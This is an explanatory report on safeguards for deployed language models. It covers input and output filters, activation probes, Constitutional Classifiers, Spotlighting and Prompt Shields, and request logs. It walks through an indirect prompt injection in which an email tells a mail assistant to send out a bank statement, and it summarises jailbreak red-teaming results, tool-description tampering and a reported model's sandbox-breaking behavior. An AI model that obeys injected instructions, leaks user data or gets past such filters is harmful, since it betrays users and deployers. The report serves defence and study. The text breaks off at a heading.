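# Filters, prompt-injection defences, request logs and verifiable records for deployed language models

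## What happens to a request, and what each layer can see

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes which piece of text probably comes next. People usually use one through a product such as a chat service or an office assistant, which surrounds the model with other software, some of it for safety and accountability. Filters, often models themselves, score requests and answers and can block them. Access rules determine which files and tools the model can reach. Logs record what happened, and a few newer systems add cryptography so that someone outside the company can check part of the record without taking the company's word for it.

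The provider is the company that runs the model and answers requests. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model in its own product or work, such as a law firm that gives its staff an assistant. People often use the word "guardrails" for all the protective software, although its parts have little in common. For example, a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon does not help a manager find out which files an assistant opened on a particular day three months earlier.

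### From the typed request to the log entry

Suppose an employee types "summarise my unread mail" into the assistant in her office software. Five of the six unread messages come from colleagues. The sixth comes from a stranger, and a sentence below the greeting tells the assistant to find the latest bank statement in the mailbox and send it to an address given in the message. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes nearly the same case, in which a user tells an agent (a model that can use tools to act, for example by reading files or sending mail) to answer the overnight messages.

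Her request first goes to an input filter, which correctly passes its four harmless words. Even a flawless filter would pass them, because the stranger's message has not yet entered the system's working text.

Next, software assembles the context, meaning all the text the model reads before it answers, whoever wrote it. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and similar programs, does this in a step Microsoft calls grounding. Copilot searches the user's mail, chats and documents, adds to her prompt whatever seems relevant, and sends the combined text to the model. It can fetch only what she has permission to open, so she can't use it to read the finance director's files. But this rule doesn't help with the sixth message, because she has permission to read both the stranger's mail and her own bank statement.

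The model then produces either an answer or a tool call, which is a request for other software to carry out an action. OpenAI gives an example in its guide to the conversation format of its gpt-oss models. When a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model writes the name of a weather function and the city, followed by a marker that ends its turn. Generation then stops. Ordinary software runs the function and adds the result (sunny, 20 degrees) to the conversation as a new message, and the longer conversation goes through the model again. Likewise, when a model is used to send email, it writes the request and a separate program sends the message.

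A deployer can put a check in this gap. Microsoft's Foundry, a platform on which companies build their own assistants, offers four checkpoints: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The tool-call and tool-response checkpoints exist only for agents, and Microsoft still labels them as previews. If the assistant fetches mail through a tool, the stranger's sentence first appears at the tool response. If the model follows the sentence, a call to send mail with an attachment appears at the tool call. This is the first visible oddity, because writing a summary doesn't require sending anything.

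However, it is odd only in light of what the employee asked for, so a check without that information would miss it. In an attack chain that Microsoft (2026) describes, someone alters the description of a tool that an agent uses, which changes the agent's behaviour. Each step still passes a check that examines one call at a time, because the organisation has approved the tool, the database query runs under the analyst's own permissions, and the outgoing call goes to a server on the approved list.

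The output filter comes last and reads the final answer. Microsoft lists several reviews that Copilot makes at this stage, including checks for security, compliance and privacy. In the bad version of our example, the answer is a good summary of six messages, but the bank statement already left through a tool call some seconds earlier. FINOS's *User/app/model firewalling/filtering*, guidance from a foundation for open-source software in finance, points out that timing is a problem even in ordinary use. A filter that needs the whole answer makes the user wait for it, while a product that shows words as they arrive may have to withdraw text she has already read.

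Checkpoints also work only if someone switches them on. Microsoft describes an agent with violence detection on the user's input and the final output, but not on tool calls or tool responses. Nothing then scans what passes between the agent and its tools, and the agent's settings override those of the underlying model. If a deployer had set up injection detection this way for the mail assistant, no filter would have scanned the stranger's message coming in or the bank statement going out.

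Finally, the system writes to its request log, the stored record of requests, answers, tool calls and filter results. A log that held only her question and the summary would omit the outgoing message she never asked for, which a log that included tool calls would show. If the system has a signed record, it comes after this and covers whatever the log or the program behind it supplied.

### One sequence of tokens

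A model can obey a sentence in somebody else's email because of the form in which text reaches it. Software splits the context into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and feeds them to the model as a single sequence. OpenAI's format distinguishes five roles and ranks them for cases where instructions conflict, in the order system, developer, user, assistant, tool. An email fetched by a tool therefore ranks last. But the labels that mark each role are also tokens in that sequence, and the model applies the ranking because it has learned to. No separate program enforces the ranking in the way that an operating system enforces file permissions.

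*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) formalizes this. Let $s$ be the developer's trusted instructions and $u$ the untrusted text. The input is the two joined end to end, $x = s \| u$. A function $E$ turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, and the model $f$ turns the sequence $E(x_1), \dots, E(x_n)$ into probabilities over possible actions, including tool calls. Each position $j$ also has a provenance $R_j$, trusted or untrusted, but $R_j$ is not an input to $f$. $E$ gives the word "send" the same vector whether it appears in $s$ or $u$.

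One can object that the definition overstates the model's difficulty, since role labels and the order of the text are evidence of who wrote what, and training can teach a model to use that evidence. But the evidence can't guarantee who wrote a text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models infer the source of a text from how it sounds and not from its label, which suggests that role labels influence models less than their designers hoped.

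SQL injection, an older software problem that looks the same as prompt injection, has a cure. An attacker types a database command into a field on a web page, and the database runs it. Programmers stop this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the field's contents to the database separately, so that it can never read the contents as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that the comparison misleads people, because a language model has no separate channel for data and only ever predicts the next token. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that someone without its privileges can manipulate into using them. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised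 queries eliminated SQL injection.

The evidence on how often prompt injection works today is mixed. The developer Simon Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, relays the result of a public challenge to extract a secret, by email, from an assistant running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody had succeeded after about 6,000 attempts. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes an internal OpenAI test in which an automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. The agent was supposed to draft an out-of-office reply but instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then trained the agent against this kind of attack.

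The 6,000 failed attacks are evidence that recent models are harder to fool. But they all targeted one test assistant, whose prompt expressly forbade it to reveal credentials or act on instructions in mail, and they don't establish a limit on what a better-equipped attacker could achieve. OpenAI still calls prompt injection "a long-term AI security challenge".

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

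The stranger's mail is an indirect prompt injection. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, and it is indirect when it arrives in a document, web page or mail that the model reads. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make the model give help it ought to refuse. Willison (2024), who gave prompt injection its name, objects to how constantly people confuse the two. His test is whether an application has joined trusted and untrusted text. If it hasn't, the attack isn't a prompt injection, though it may be a jailbreak.

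When choosing a defence, it is more useful to distinguish attacks by who carries them out and who is harmed. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, and the victim is usually someone outside the conversation, such as the target of a fraud that the model helped to write. In an indirect injection, the attacker may have no account on the system, and the victim is the user or her employer. Microsoft makes the same distinction in the documentation for its Prompt Shields filter. It lists the user as the attacker in "user prompt attacks" and a third party as the attacker in "document attacks", and scans for them at different points.

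Training a model to refuse dangerous topics therefore does little to protect the employee, because sending a bank statement is not a dangerous topic and she might ask for it herself tomorrow. But she is on the side of the defence, so the system can ask her whether she wants the message sent. This check would be pointless against a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker and would confirm the request.

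A user can also be an injector. If a customer persuades a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's rules, the shop, as the deployer, bears the loss.

### When a filter is wrong

Filters make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless item that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a harmful item that it lets through. Two examples from Microsoft can illustrate these errors. The first is a friendly note to John with a link he had asked for, and blocking it would be a false positive. The second is an instruction hidden in a document, which tells the assistant to announce on the company blog that the company has suffered a security breach. Letting it through would be a false negative. The second example also shows that filtering is hard because the same sentence would be an ordinary work instruction if it came from the head of communications.

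A filter typically scores each item and acts on those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold catches more hostile messages but also blocks more harmless ones. When hostile messages are rare, most of the messages a filter blocks can be harmless, even if it seldom makes mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that a million harmless messages and ten hostile ones arrive in a day, and that a filter catches nine of the ten but wrongly blocks one harmless message in a thousand. Of the 1,009 messages it blocks, 1,000 are harmless.

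Some deployers respond by letting the filter mark items without blocking them. For this reason, Microsoft's filter reports "detected" and "filtered" as separate values. An item can be detected but not filtered, so a detection in the log doesn't prove that the item was blocked.

Skilled attackers also write their text to get past the filter. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) acknowledges that filters that classify incoming text as malicious or ordinary usually miss fully developed attacks, because catching them means detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

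### Hashes and signatures

Two cryptographic tools matter for records. The first is the hash, a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data changes. If someone changes "six messages" to "five messages" in a log entry, the entry's new hash won't match the old one. By itself, a hash catches accidental changes better than deliberate ones, because whoever alters the entry can also compute and store a new hash. To catch deliberate changes, the original hash has to be stored where that person can't reach it.

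A digital signature is a mark that the signer makes with a secret key and anyone can check with the matching public key. *Digital Signatures*, from the US standards institute NIST, explains that a signature gives assurance that the claimed signer did sign and that nobody has modified the information since. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can use the signature as evidence before a third party, because the signer can't easily disown it.

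Suppose the provider signs the statement "the assistant sent no mail at 09:14". The employee's lawyer can use the signature to show that the provider made the statement and that its wording is intact, but not whether it is true. If the provider signs a log that omits the tool call, the log is authentic but incomplete.

### Four jobs

The controls along the employee's request do four different jobs, and the bank statement is a convenient way to tell them apart.

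Preventing the event means the model never generates a request to send the statement, because a filter removed the stranger's mail or the model's training made it ignore the mail.

Defences that limit damage are designed on the assumption that prevention will sometimes fail. An assistant that can read mail but not send it may still write a foolish summary, but it can't email the statement to anyone. David C describes a rule, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. A stranger can't send mail from the employee's account, so the assistant can't either while it reads the stranger's message. The drawback is that the assistant also can't act on a reasonable request from a customer.

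Another rule of thumb is to avoid giving an agent private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside all at once, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". A mail assistant that can send email has all three. Meta's version allows an agent at most two, unless a human approves. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security project OWASP, finds both rules helpful but incomplete because researchers have already shown attacks that work with only two.

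Logging does not prevent or limit an attack as it happens, but it can help end the attack sooner. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input, output and tool use. He argues that attackers usually have to refine an attack, and that their failed tool calls may reveal them early. FINOS says that some abuse is visible only across many requests that each look innocent.

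Proving something to an outsider is the rarest of the four. An auditor, a customer or a court may have no reason to believe the company that keeps the log. Signatures, logs that reveal later changes, and hardware that can sign a statement about which program it loaded all help.

A control can do one of these jobs well and be useless for the others, so it makes little sense to ask whether a filter or a log "works". It is more useful to ask what the control sees, what it stops, what it misses, and whom one must trust for those answers to hold. These questions apply to laws about logging as well as to software. The input filter described at the beginning sees four words, stops some jailbreaks and misses the mail. The employee has to trust that the deployer configured it and that the provider ran it, and she can check neither.

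## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: filtering requests and answers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop jailbreaks, especially those seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude is already trained to refuse such requests, but users keep finding wordings that get past the training. The classifiers are separate filters around the model, so they can still block an answer if a user gets Claude to produce one.

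Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, aimed to stop universal jailbreaks rather than every jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets detailed answers to the great majority of questions in a dangerous field. A novice can't check the chemistry herself and needs reliable help with many steps in a row, so an occasional leak helps her much less than a method that keeps working. In the paper's illustrative model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of ten detailed answers in a row is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. Assuming independence favours the defender, though, because someone who has got past a filter once can probably use the same method again.

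### From a written list to a threshold

The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary English, of the content the filter should allow and the content it should block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the research, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but forbidding recipes for mustard gas. Listing allowed content matters because a filter that has learned only what is forbidden tends to block harmless content that resembles it.

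Anthropic uses models to write the thousands of examples it needs to turn the list into a filter. A version of Claude that has not been trained to refuse writes harmless and harmful requests for every category, then answers them. Software makes more examples from these by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Contractors supply ordinary harmless requests. Anthropic then trains smaller Claude models on the whole collection to tell harmful examples from harmless ones. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the list and generate new examples.

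The 2025 system had two filters. The input filter read the request. The output filter read the answer as Claude wrote it, without the request, and produced a new score at every token. Let $t_{1:T}$ be the complete answer, and let $y = 1$ if that answer is harmful. After the first $T'$ tokens, the filter estimates

$$p(y = 1 \mid t_{1:T'}),$$

the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the software stops the answer. The user can therefore read the answer as it arrives.

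Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two filters and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. Under one limit, refusals could rise by at most half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The company that runs such a filter therefore partly decides its false-positive rate.

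Anthropic tuned an early prototype for robustness, and it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Anthropic invited 405 people to red-team the prototype (attack it as a test) and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. Nobody found a method that got all ten test questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

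The first version refused 44% of traffic, too much for a commercial product, so the researchers built a second version with a longer list of allowed content and new thresholds. The new filters cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts that Anthropic generated by machine from 86% to 4.4%. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

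In a public trial in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get past the filters on eight questions. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. Participants had an advantage over real criminals because an automatic grader immediately showed them whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in a real product it could have updated them after the first successes.

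In these early systems, the input filter stopped most of the attacks that got past Claude's training. Sharma and colleagues tested a sample of prompts from the first round of red-teaming and found that 14% succeeded against Claude's training alone. Adding an input filter cut this to 2%, and adding an output filter as well cut it to 0.5%. This is a good reason to check requests before the model runs, but the result applies only to the attacks in that sample.

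### Reading the answer together with the request

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a general weakness of the two-filter design in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. An attacker could split a harmful meaning between the request and the answer so that neither looked harmful on its own.

Attacks of this kind usually make the model less competent, which makes them less useful to attackers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right. Under one attack it got 32.3%, but under another it got 49%. The researchers take this variation as a sign that attackers can probably find methods that weaken the model even less.

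The researchers' remedy is an exchange classifier, a single filter that first scores the request alone and then scores the request and answer together as the answer appears. Nobody could tell whether "the second one, for about an hour" is a harmful answer without knowing the question. The start of an answer may also clarify a puzzling request. They found that attacks which had passed the input filter often became detectable once Claude started to respond.

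The main limitation of any filter that runs only before the model is that it may miss obscure requests that the model can understand. A more powerful input filter could work out some of these requests, but it might have to be nearly as capable as the model it protects, and would then cost nearly as much to run. The beginning of the model's answer shows how it has understood the request, and the provider is already paying to generate that answer.

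The change needed no special training, since the team used its existing input filter as the exchange classifier. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in about 695,000 attempts on the older design and two in about 226,000 attempts on the new one. A high-risk vulnerability here means an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The improvement is plausible, but the numbers are small, since the older system's rate would have produced about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts.

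The new filter also cost 50% more to run, because a larger model now read the answers.

### A probe inside the model

A company can save money by running the expensive filter on fewer exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues used a cascade, in which a smaller model screened every exchange and passed about 10% of traffic to the larger model. If the smaller model flags a harmless exchange, the company pays for a second check but the user still gets an answer, so the smaller model's threshold for flagging can be low.

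The small model still had to read every exchange, and it accounted for about 77% of the cascade's cost. The researchers therefore replaced it with a linear probe. As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and normally discards them after use. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b.$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations from all the model's layers at token $t$, $W$ holds the weights, and $b$ is a constant. The result $z_t$ is a logit, a score that the sigmoid function converts into a probability. A logit of zero corresponds to a 50% probability of harm, and higher values mean harm is more likely.

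The probe needs very little extra computation because it reuses what the model has already computed. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the researchers calculate that a probe on all layers would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate filter with four billion parameters would need about eight billion.

A single odd token can produce a high score in a harmless answer, so during training the probe averages its logits over the last $M = 16$ tokens:

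$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}.$$

If one token scores 8 and the fifteen before it score zero, the average is only 0.5. A run of suspicious tokens still produces a high average. In use, the system keeps a running average that favours recent tokens, so it needs to store only one number.

Training the probe is also difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, and many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly. If two exchanges share the same opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the opening, although nothing in it is harmful. The researchers therefore weight the error at each token in proportion to $e^{\bar z_t / \tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how strongly high scores dominate. This weighting almost removes the penalty for rating the opening harmless. It heavily penalises a confident false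 alarm, which is appropriate because in use one alarm stops the rest of the answer.

The probe nearly matched a separate filter built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. But it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is a good reason not to let it refuse anything by itself. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone.

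### The production system

The final design protects Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores every exchange while the model is answering. If its score exceeds a threshold, a second filter, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange and produces its own logit. The system then combines the two:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Suppose the probe gives 2 and the second filter gives −3 (both numbers are invented). The combined score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so with a threshold of zero the answer would continue. If the second filter had given −1, the score would be 0.65 and the answer would stop. The second filter can therefore outweigh the probe, but only if its score is fairly strongly negative.

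Anthropic ran this system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, in which a filter scores exchanges without affecting what users receive. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second filter, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. In a separate test, red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

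The researchers compare four systems. Costs are relative to their own version of the older design with separate input and output filters.

| System | Computing cost of the filters (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | Refusals (% of production traffic) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output filters | 100.0 | 0.01871 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150.0 | 0.00885 | 0.038 |
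| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036 |
| Production system with probe | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050 |

The clearest improvement is in how much computation the classifiers need. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the production system would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.0.

The evidence on robustness is too weak to support the precision of the reported rates. The production system's rate is based on one vulnerability, and the same number of attempts would have produced between three and four at the older design's rate. Anthropic also changed the rewards, half of the test questions and the protected model between the first round and the last.

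The test results for the two-stage cascade also call for caution, because they depend on who looked for jailbreaks and for how long. Participants in the reward programme found no universal jailbreak that matched an unguarded model's level of detail. But Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

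### Two refusal rates for the older system

The older design has two refusal rates across the two papers, 0.38% and 0.073%, because the figures come from different filters and different measurements.

Sharma and colleagues found that their chemical-weapons filters increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That is about 19 conversations, and Anthropic's own post says the increase was not statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues built a later version of the two-filter design with newer filters, a broader list covering all four kinds of weapon, and new thresholds. The 0.073% is that version's refusal rate in its first week in production.

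Anthropic says the production system cut refusals by 87%, from 0.38 to 0.05, but the fall is just under a third if the baseline is 0.073. The production system also refuses slightly more than the exchange classifier and the cascade that came before it, so its advantages over them are lower cost and perhaps greater robustness.

### What 500 flags contain

As with the rare hostile messages discussed earlier, most of these flags could be false because harmful exchanges are rare. At the rates from the shadow deployment, a million exchanges would lead to 55,000 escalations and 500 flags. If we assume, for illustration, that ten of the million exchanges are harmful and the system catches nine of them, 491 of the 500 flags would be false. If a hundred were harmful and the system caught ninety, 410 of the flags would still be false.

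Users don't see most of the first stage's mistakes, because 54,500 of the 55,000 escalated exchanges continue as normal after the second look. The tenth harmful exchange also goes through, without being flagged.

A flag can therefore justify stopping an answer, which is a fairly minor inconvenience to a harmless user, but it is poor evidence against a person. Anthropic has suggested that it could watch for users who set off the filters repeatedly and investigate them more closely. Repeated flags are better evidence than one flag, but they are weaker than they look because false alarms aren't spread randomly across users. A toxicologist who asks about poisons every working day will set off more false alarms than a novelist who asks once.

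### Filters at other companies

OpenAI also uses a filter that needs little compute to decide what a more compute-intensive one should read. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first determines whether content relates to biology, and only relevant content goes on to the second tier. Anthropic's probe checks for signs of a jailbreak instead. A topic is probably easier to recognise than a bad intention, but a topic filter also sends harmless content, such as biology students' homework, to the second tier. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* ties such safeguards to the company's own risk levels. In July 2025 OpenAI decided to treat that agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which activated the safeguards.

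Google uses probes in its Gemini models to detect misuse for cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that existing probes worked less well on much longer inputs, and designed new ones for such inputs. Like Anthropic, they got the best accuracy for little compute by pairing a probe with a separate model. The finding about long inputs is also relevant to Anthropic's probe, because Cunningham and colleagues cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens when they compared probes with other filters.

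*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested a similar idea on open-weight models. Its probe reads the model's activations during the first few tokens of the answer, before any harmful text appears. Combined with a check on the prompt, the probe reduced the success rate of one family of attacks from 68% to 8% on a Mistral model and from 53% to 0% on a Llama model. This supports Anthropic's conclusion that the start of an answer contains evidence that the request may lack. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the probe, so the probe protects a deployer against its users but doesn't stop a malicious deployer.

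### Filters on the newest models

Anthropic now uses filters to decide who gets which version of its most capable model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's filters block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research. Older models answer the blocked requests instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. A user whose request is blocked by mistake still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one, which makes a strict filter easier to tolerate.

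Anthropic has spent much of 2026 trying to block less. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% but continued to block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. However, the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic, 2026), published in September, says that the company chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks, and that its filters will therefore block some harmless uses. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, 2026), published three weeks later, describes a similar margin as temporary while the company works on false positives. Anthropic had found no critical-severity jailbreak for either model.

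In November, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it says the safeguards are equally robust. The drop in blocks can't confirm this, since a filter would block less if it were either more accurate or more lenient. The 0.05% figure from the shadow deployment doesn't carry over to Fable, because it comes from a filter for weapons-related content on Sonnet 4.5, and a filter that blocks most biology research covers much more content.

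OpenAI also combines filters with restrictions on access. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists trust-based access alongside biological and chemical safeguards for a model that the company tested on medicinal chemistry and genomics. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes blocking safeguards and monitoring as two of several layers.

### What the filter leaves open

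There are theoretical reasons not to rely on filters alone. One involves time-lock puzzles, which are messages that anyone can lock quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computation. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that if such puzzles exist, someone can construct a model for which no prompt filter much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful requests from harmless ones. These models are contrived, as the researchers acknowledge, so the proof gives no failure rate for Claude's filters. The proof also concerns filters outside the model, so it doesn't apply to Anthropic's probe, which uses the model's own activations. That doesn't guarantee that the probe works.

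Other gaps follow from the classifiers' design. They check for a list of weapons-related content, so they correctly pass a request for help with a fraud, and any protection has to come from Claude's training or another filter. The stranger's email about the bank statement would pass for the same reason. The classifiers also score one exchange at a time, so they can miss a harmful project split into many harmless-looking requests.

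Finally, a user cannot check that the filter ran. During the first round of red-teaming, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. Anthropic could find the error because it could inspect its own system, but a customer sees only an answer or a refusal and could not have traced the cause.

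## Microsoft 365 Copilot: defending an assistant that reads other people's text

Anthropic's weapons filters would let through the stranger's email about the bank statement, so an assistant that reads mail needs other defences. Microsoft (2025) describes how it protects products such as Copilot against indirect prompt injection. The company tries to stop the model from following instructions in other people's text, but it accepts that some injections may succeed, so it also tries to make those harmless.

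Microsoft calls a defence probabilistic if it makes an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic if it guarantees that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does. Telling a model to ignore commands in email is probabilistic, because the model may follow them anyway, while removing the assistant's ability to send email is deterministic. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where it can build them, but considers deterministic detection of injections an unsolved research problem.

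### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting is Microsoft's method for helping a model distinguish documents from instructions. Software alters the untrusted text before adding it to the model's context. In the system prompt, which holds standing instructions, the developer explains the alteration and tells the model not to obey anything in the altered text.

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tests three versions of spotlighting. Delimiting puts a marker before and after the document. Datamarking puts a marker between all the words, so that "In this manner Cosette" becomes "In^this^manner^Cosette". Encoding rewrites the whole document in a code that a capable model can read, such as base64.

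The researchers generated 1,000 documents that each told the model to forget its task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised them without these defences, the attack succeeded around 60% of the time. Delimiting cut that rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. When the same model answered questions about the documents, the attack succeeded 8% of the time with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

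Datamarking did not measurably lower the model's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at such tests, although GPT-4 could mostly handle the encoded text. The researchers therefore recommend encoding only for the most capable models and datamarking for the rest.

All of these results come from 2023 models and variations on one simple attack, so they give no estimate of how often an injection would succeed against Copilot today. Researchers also disagree about why Spotlighting works. Hines and colleagues designed the marks as a continuous signal of where the text came from. Google's researchers report in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) that in their tests the marks worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger the model. Google inserted a mark every eight characters and Microsoft inserted one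 between words, so each explanation may be right about its own version. If Google's explanation holds generally, the marks give the model little information about where the text came from, and it's less clear that they would help against unfamiliar attacks.

### Prompt Shields and ranked instructions

Prompt Shields is a filter that Microsoft trained on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating. *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks* (Zarfati, 2024) introduced it as an extension of an older jailbreak filter. Prompt Shields checks outside text before it can influence the model's answer. The application then has to block the text or take some other precaution. Alerts can also go to Microsoft's Defender security software, where staff can compare them with other suspicious events.

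The filter is probabilistic, and it probably does worst against techniques unlike those in its training data. Even when the filter is right, blocking can remove legitimate content. If the stranger's email had contained a real invoice as well as the injection, discarding the email would have removed both.

Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports a test of another filter, PromptGuard, which discards any email or document it flags. Under one attack on a small model, PromptGuard blocked slightly more attempts than a rival defence, but the agent completed the user's real task only 16.19% of the time.

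Developers can also train the model to rank instructions by their source, as OpenAI does. For example, they can give it cases in which a retrieved email contradicts the user, and reward it for following the user. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol, which were 99.99% robustness against direct attacks on the ranking and 97.13% against indirect injections. If these scores count single attempts, about one direct attack in 10,000 succeeds, compared with about one indirect attack in 35. Indirect attacks may be harder to resist because the agent has to use the information in an email while ignoring any commands in it.

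More training examples don't necessarily make a model better at resisting attacks. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology used two automated tools to attack the small model Qwen3-4B, then retrained a separate copy on each tool's successful attacks. According to Help Net Security, one tool supplied 7,132 attacks and the other 4,282. New attacks succeeded on as many as 19 of 40 difficult tasks against the copy trained on the larger set, and on at most 11 against the other. The researchers think the tools mostly reworded a few tricks. Forty tasks is a small test, but they saw the same pattern in three of four setups.

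Their own system rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. An agent that did this reliably wouldn't send a bank statement when asked to summarize unread mail.

### Blocked routes, consent and access limits

An assistant can leak data without sending mail, because its answer may contain a link or other element that makes the user's software contact an outside server. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported one such route, Microsoft blocked it and looked for variants. It also stopped its products from producing certain untrusted links. Ordinary software applies these rules, so they are deterministic whatever the model has read.

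However, rules that restrict outgoing data don't help when the attacker wants to influence the assistant's answer. Microsoft gives the hypothetical example of a finance chief who clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog. Weeks later, her assistant strongly recommends a particular supplier, and the company signs a contract worth millions. The attacker has stolen no data, and the recommendation looks like any other.

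Microsoft relies on the user's consent where it can't sufficiently detect or limit an attack. In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but the user must approve the text and send it herself. The software can guarantee that the email isn't sent until she clicks, but not that she reads it properly. She would probably notice an unexpected email to a stranger with her bank statement attached, but she might well miss one changed account number in a long draft.

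Access limits determine what an injection can reach. Copilot normally has the user's permissions, but an organisation can label sensitive files and use Microsoft's Purview software to prevent Copilot from summarising them. If such a rule covers the bank statement, the stranger can't get its contents through Copilot, but the employee can't ask Copilot about it either. Researchers are also developing designs, including Microsoft's FIDES and Google's CaMeL, that separate instructions from data so that untrusted text has less control over what an agent does.

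### EchoLeak

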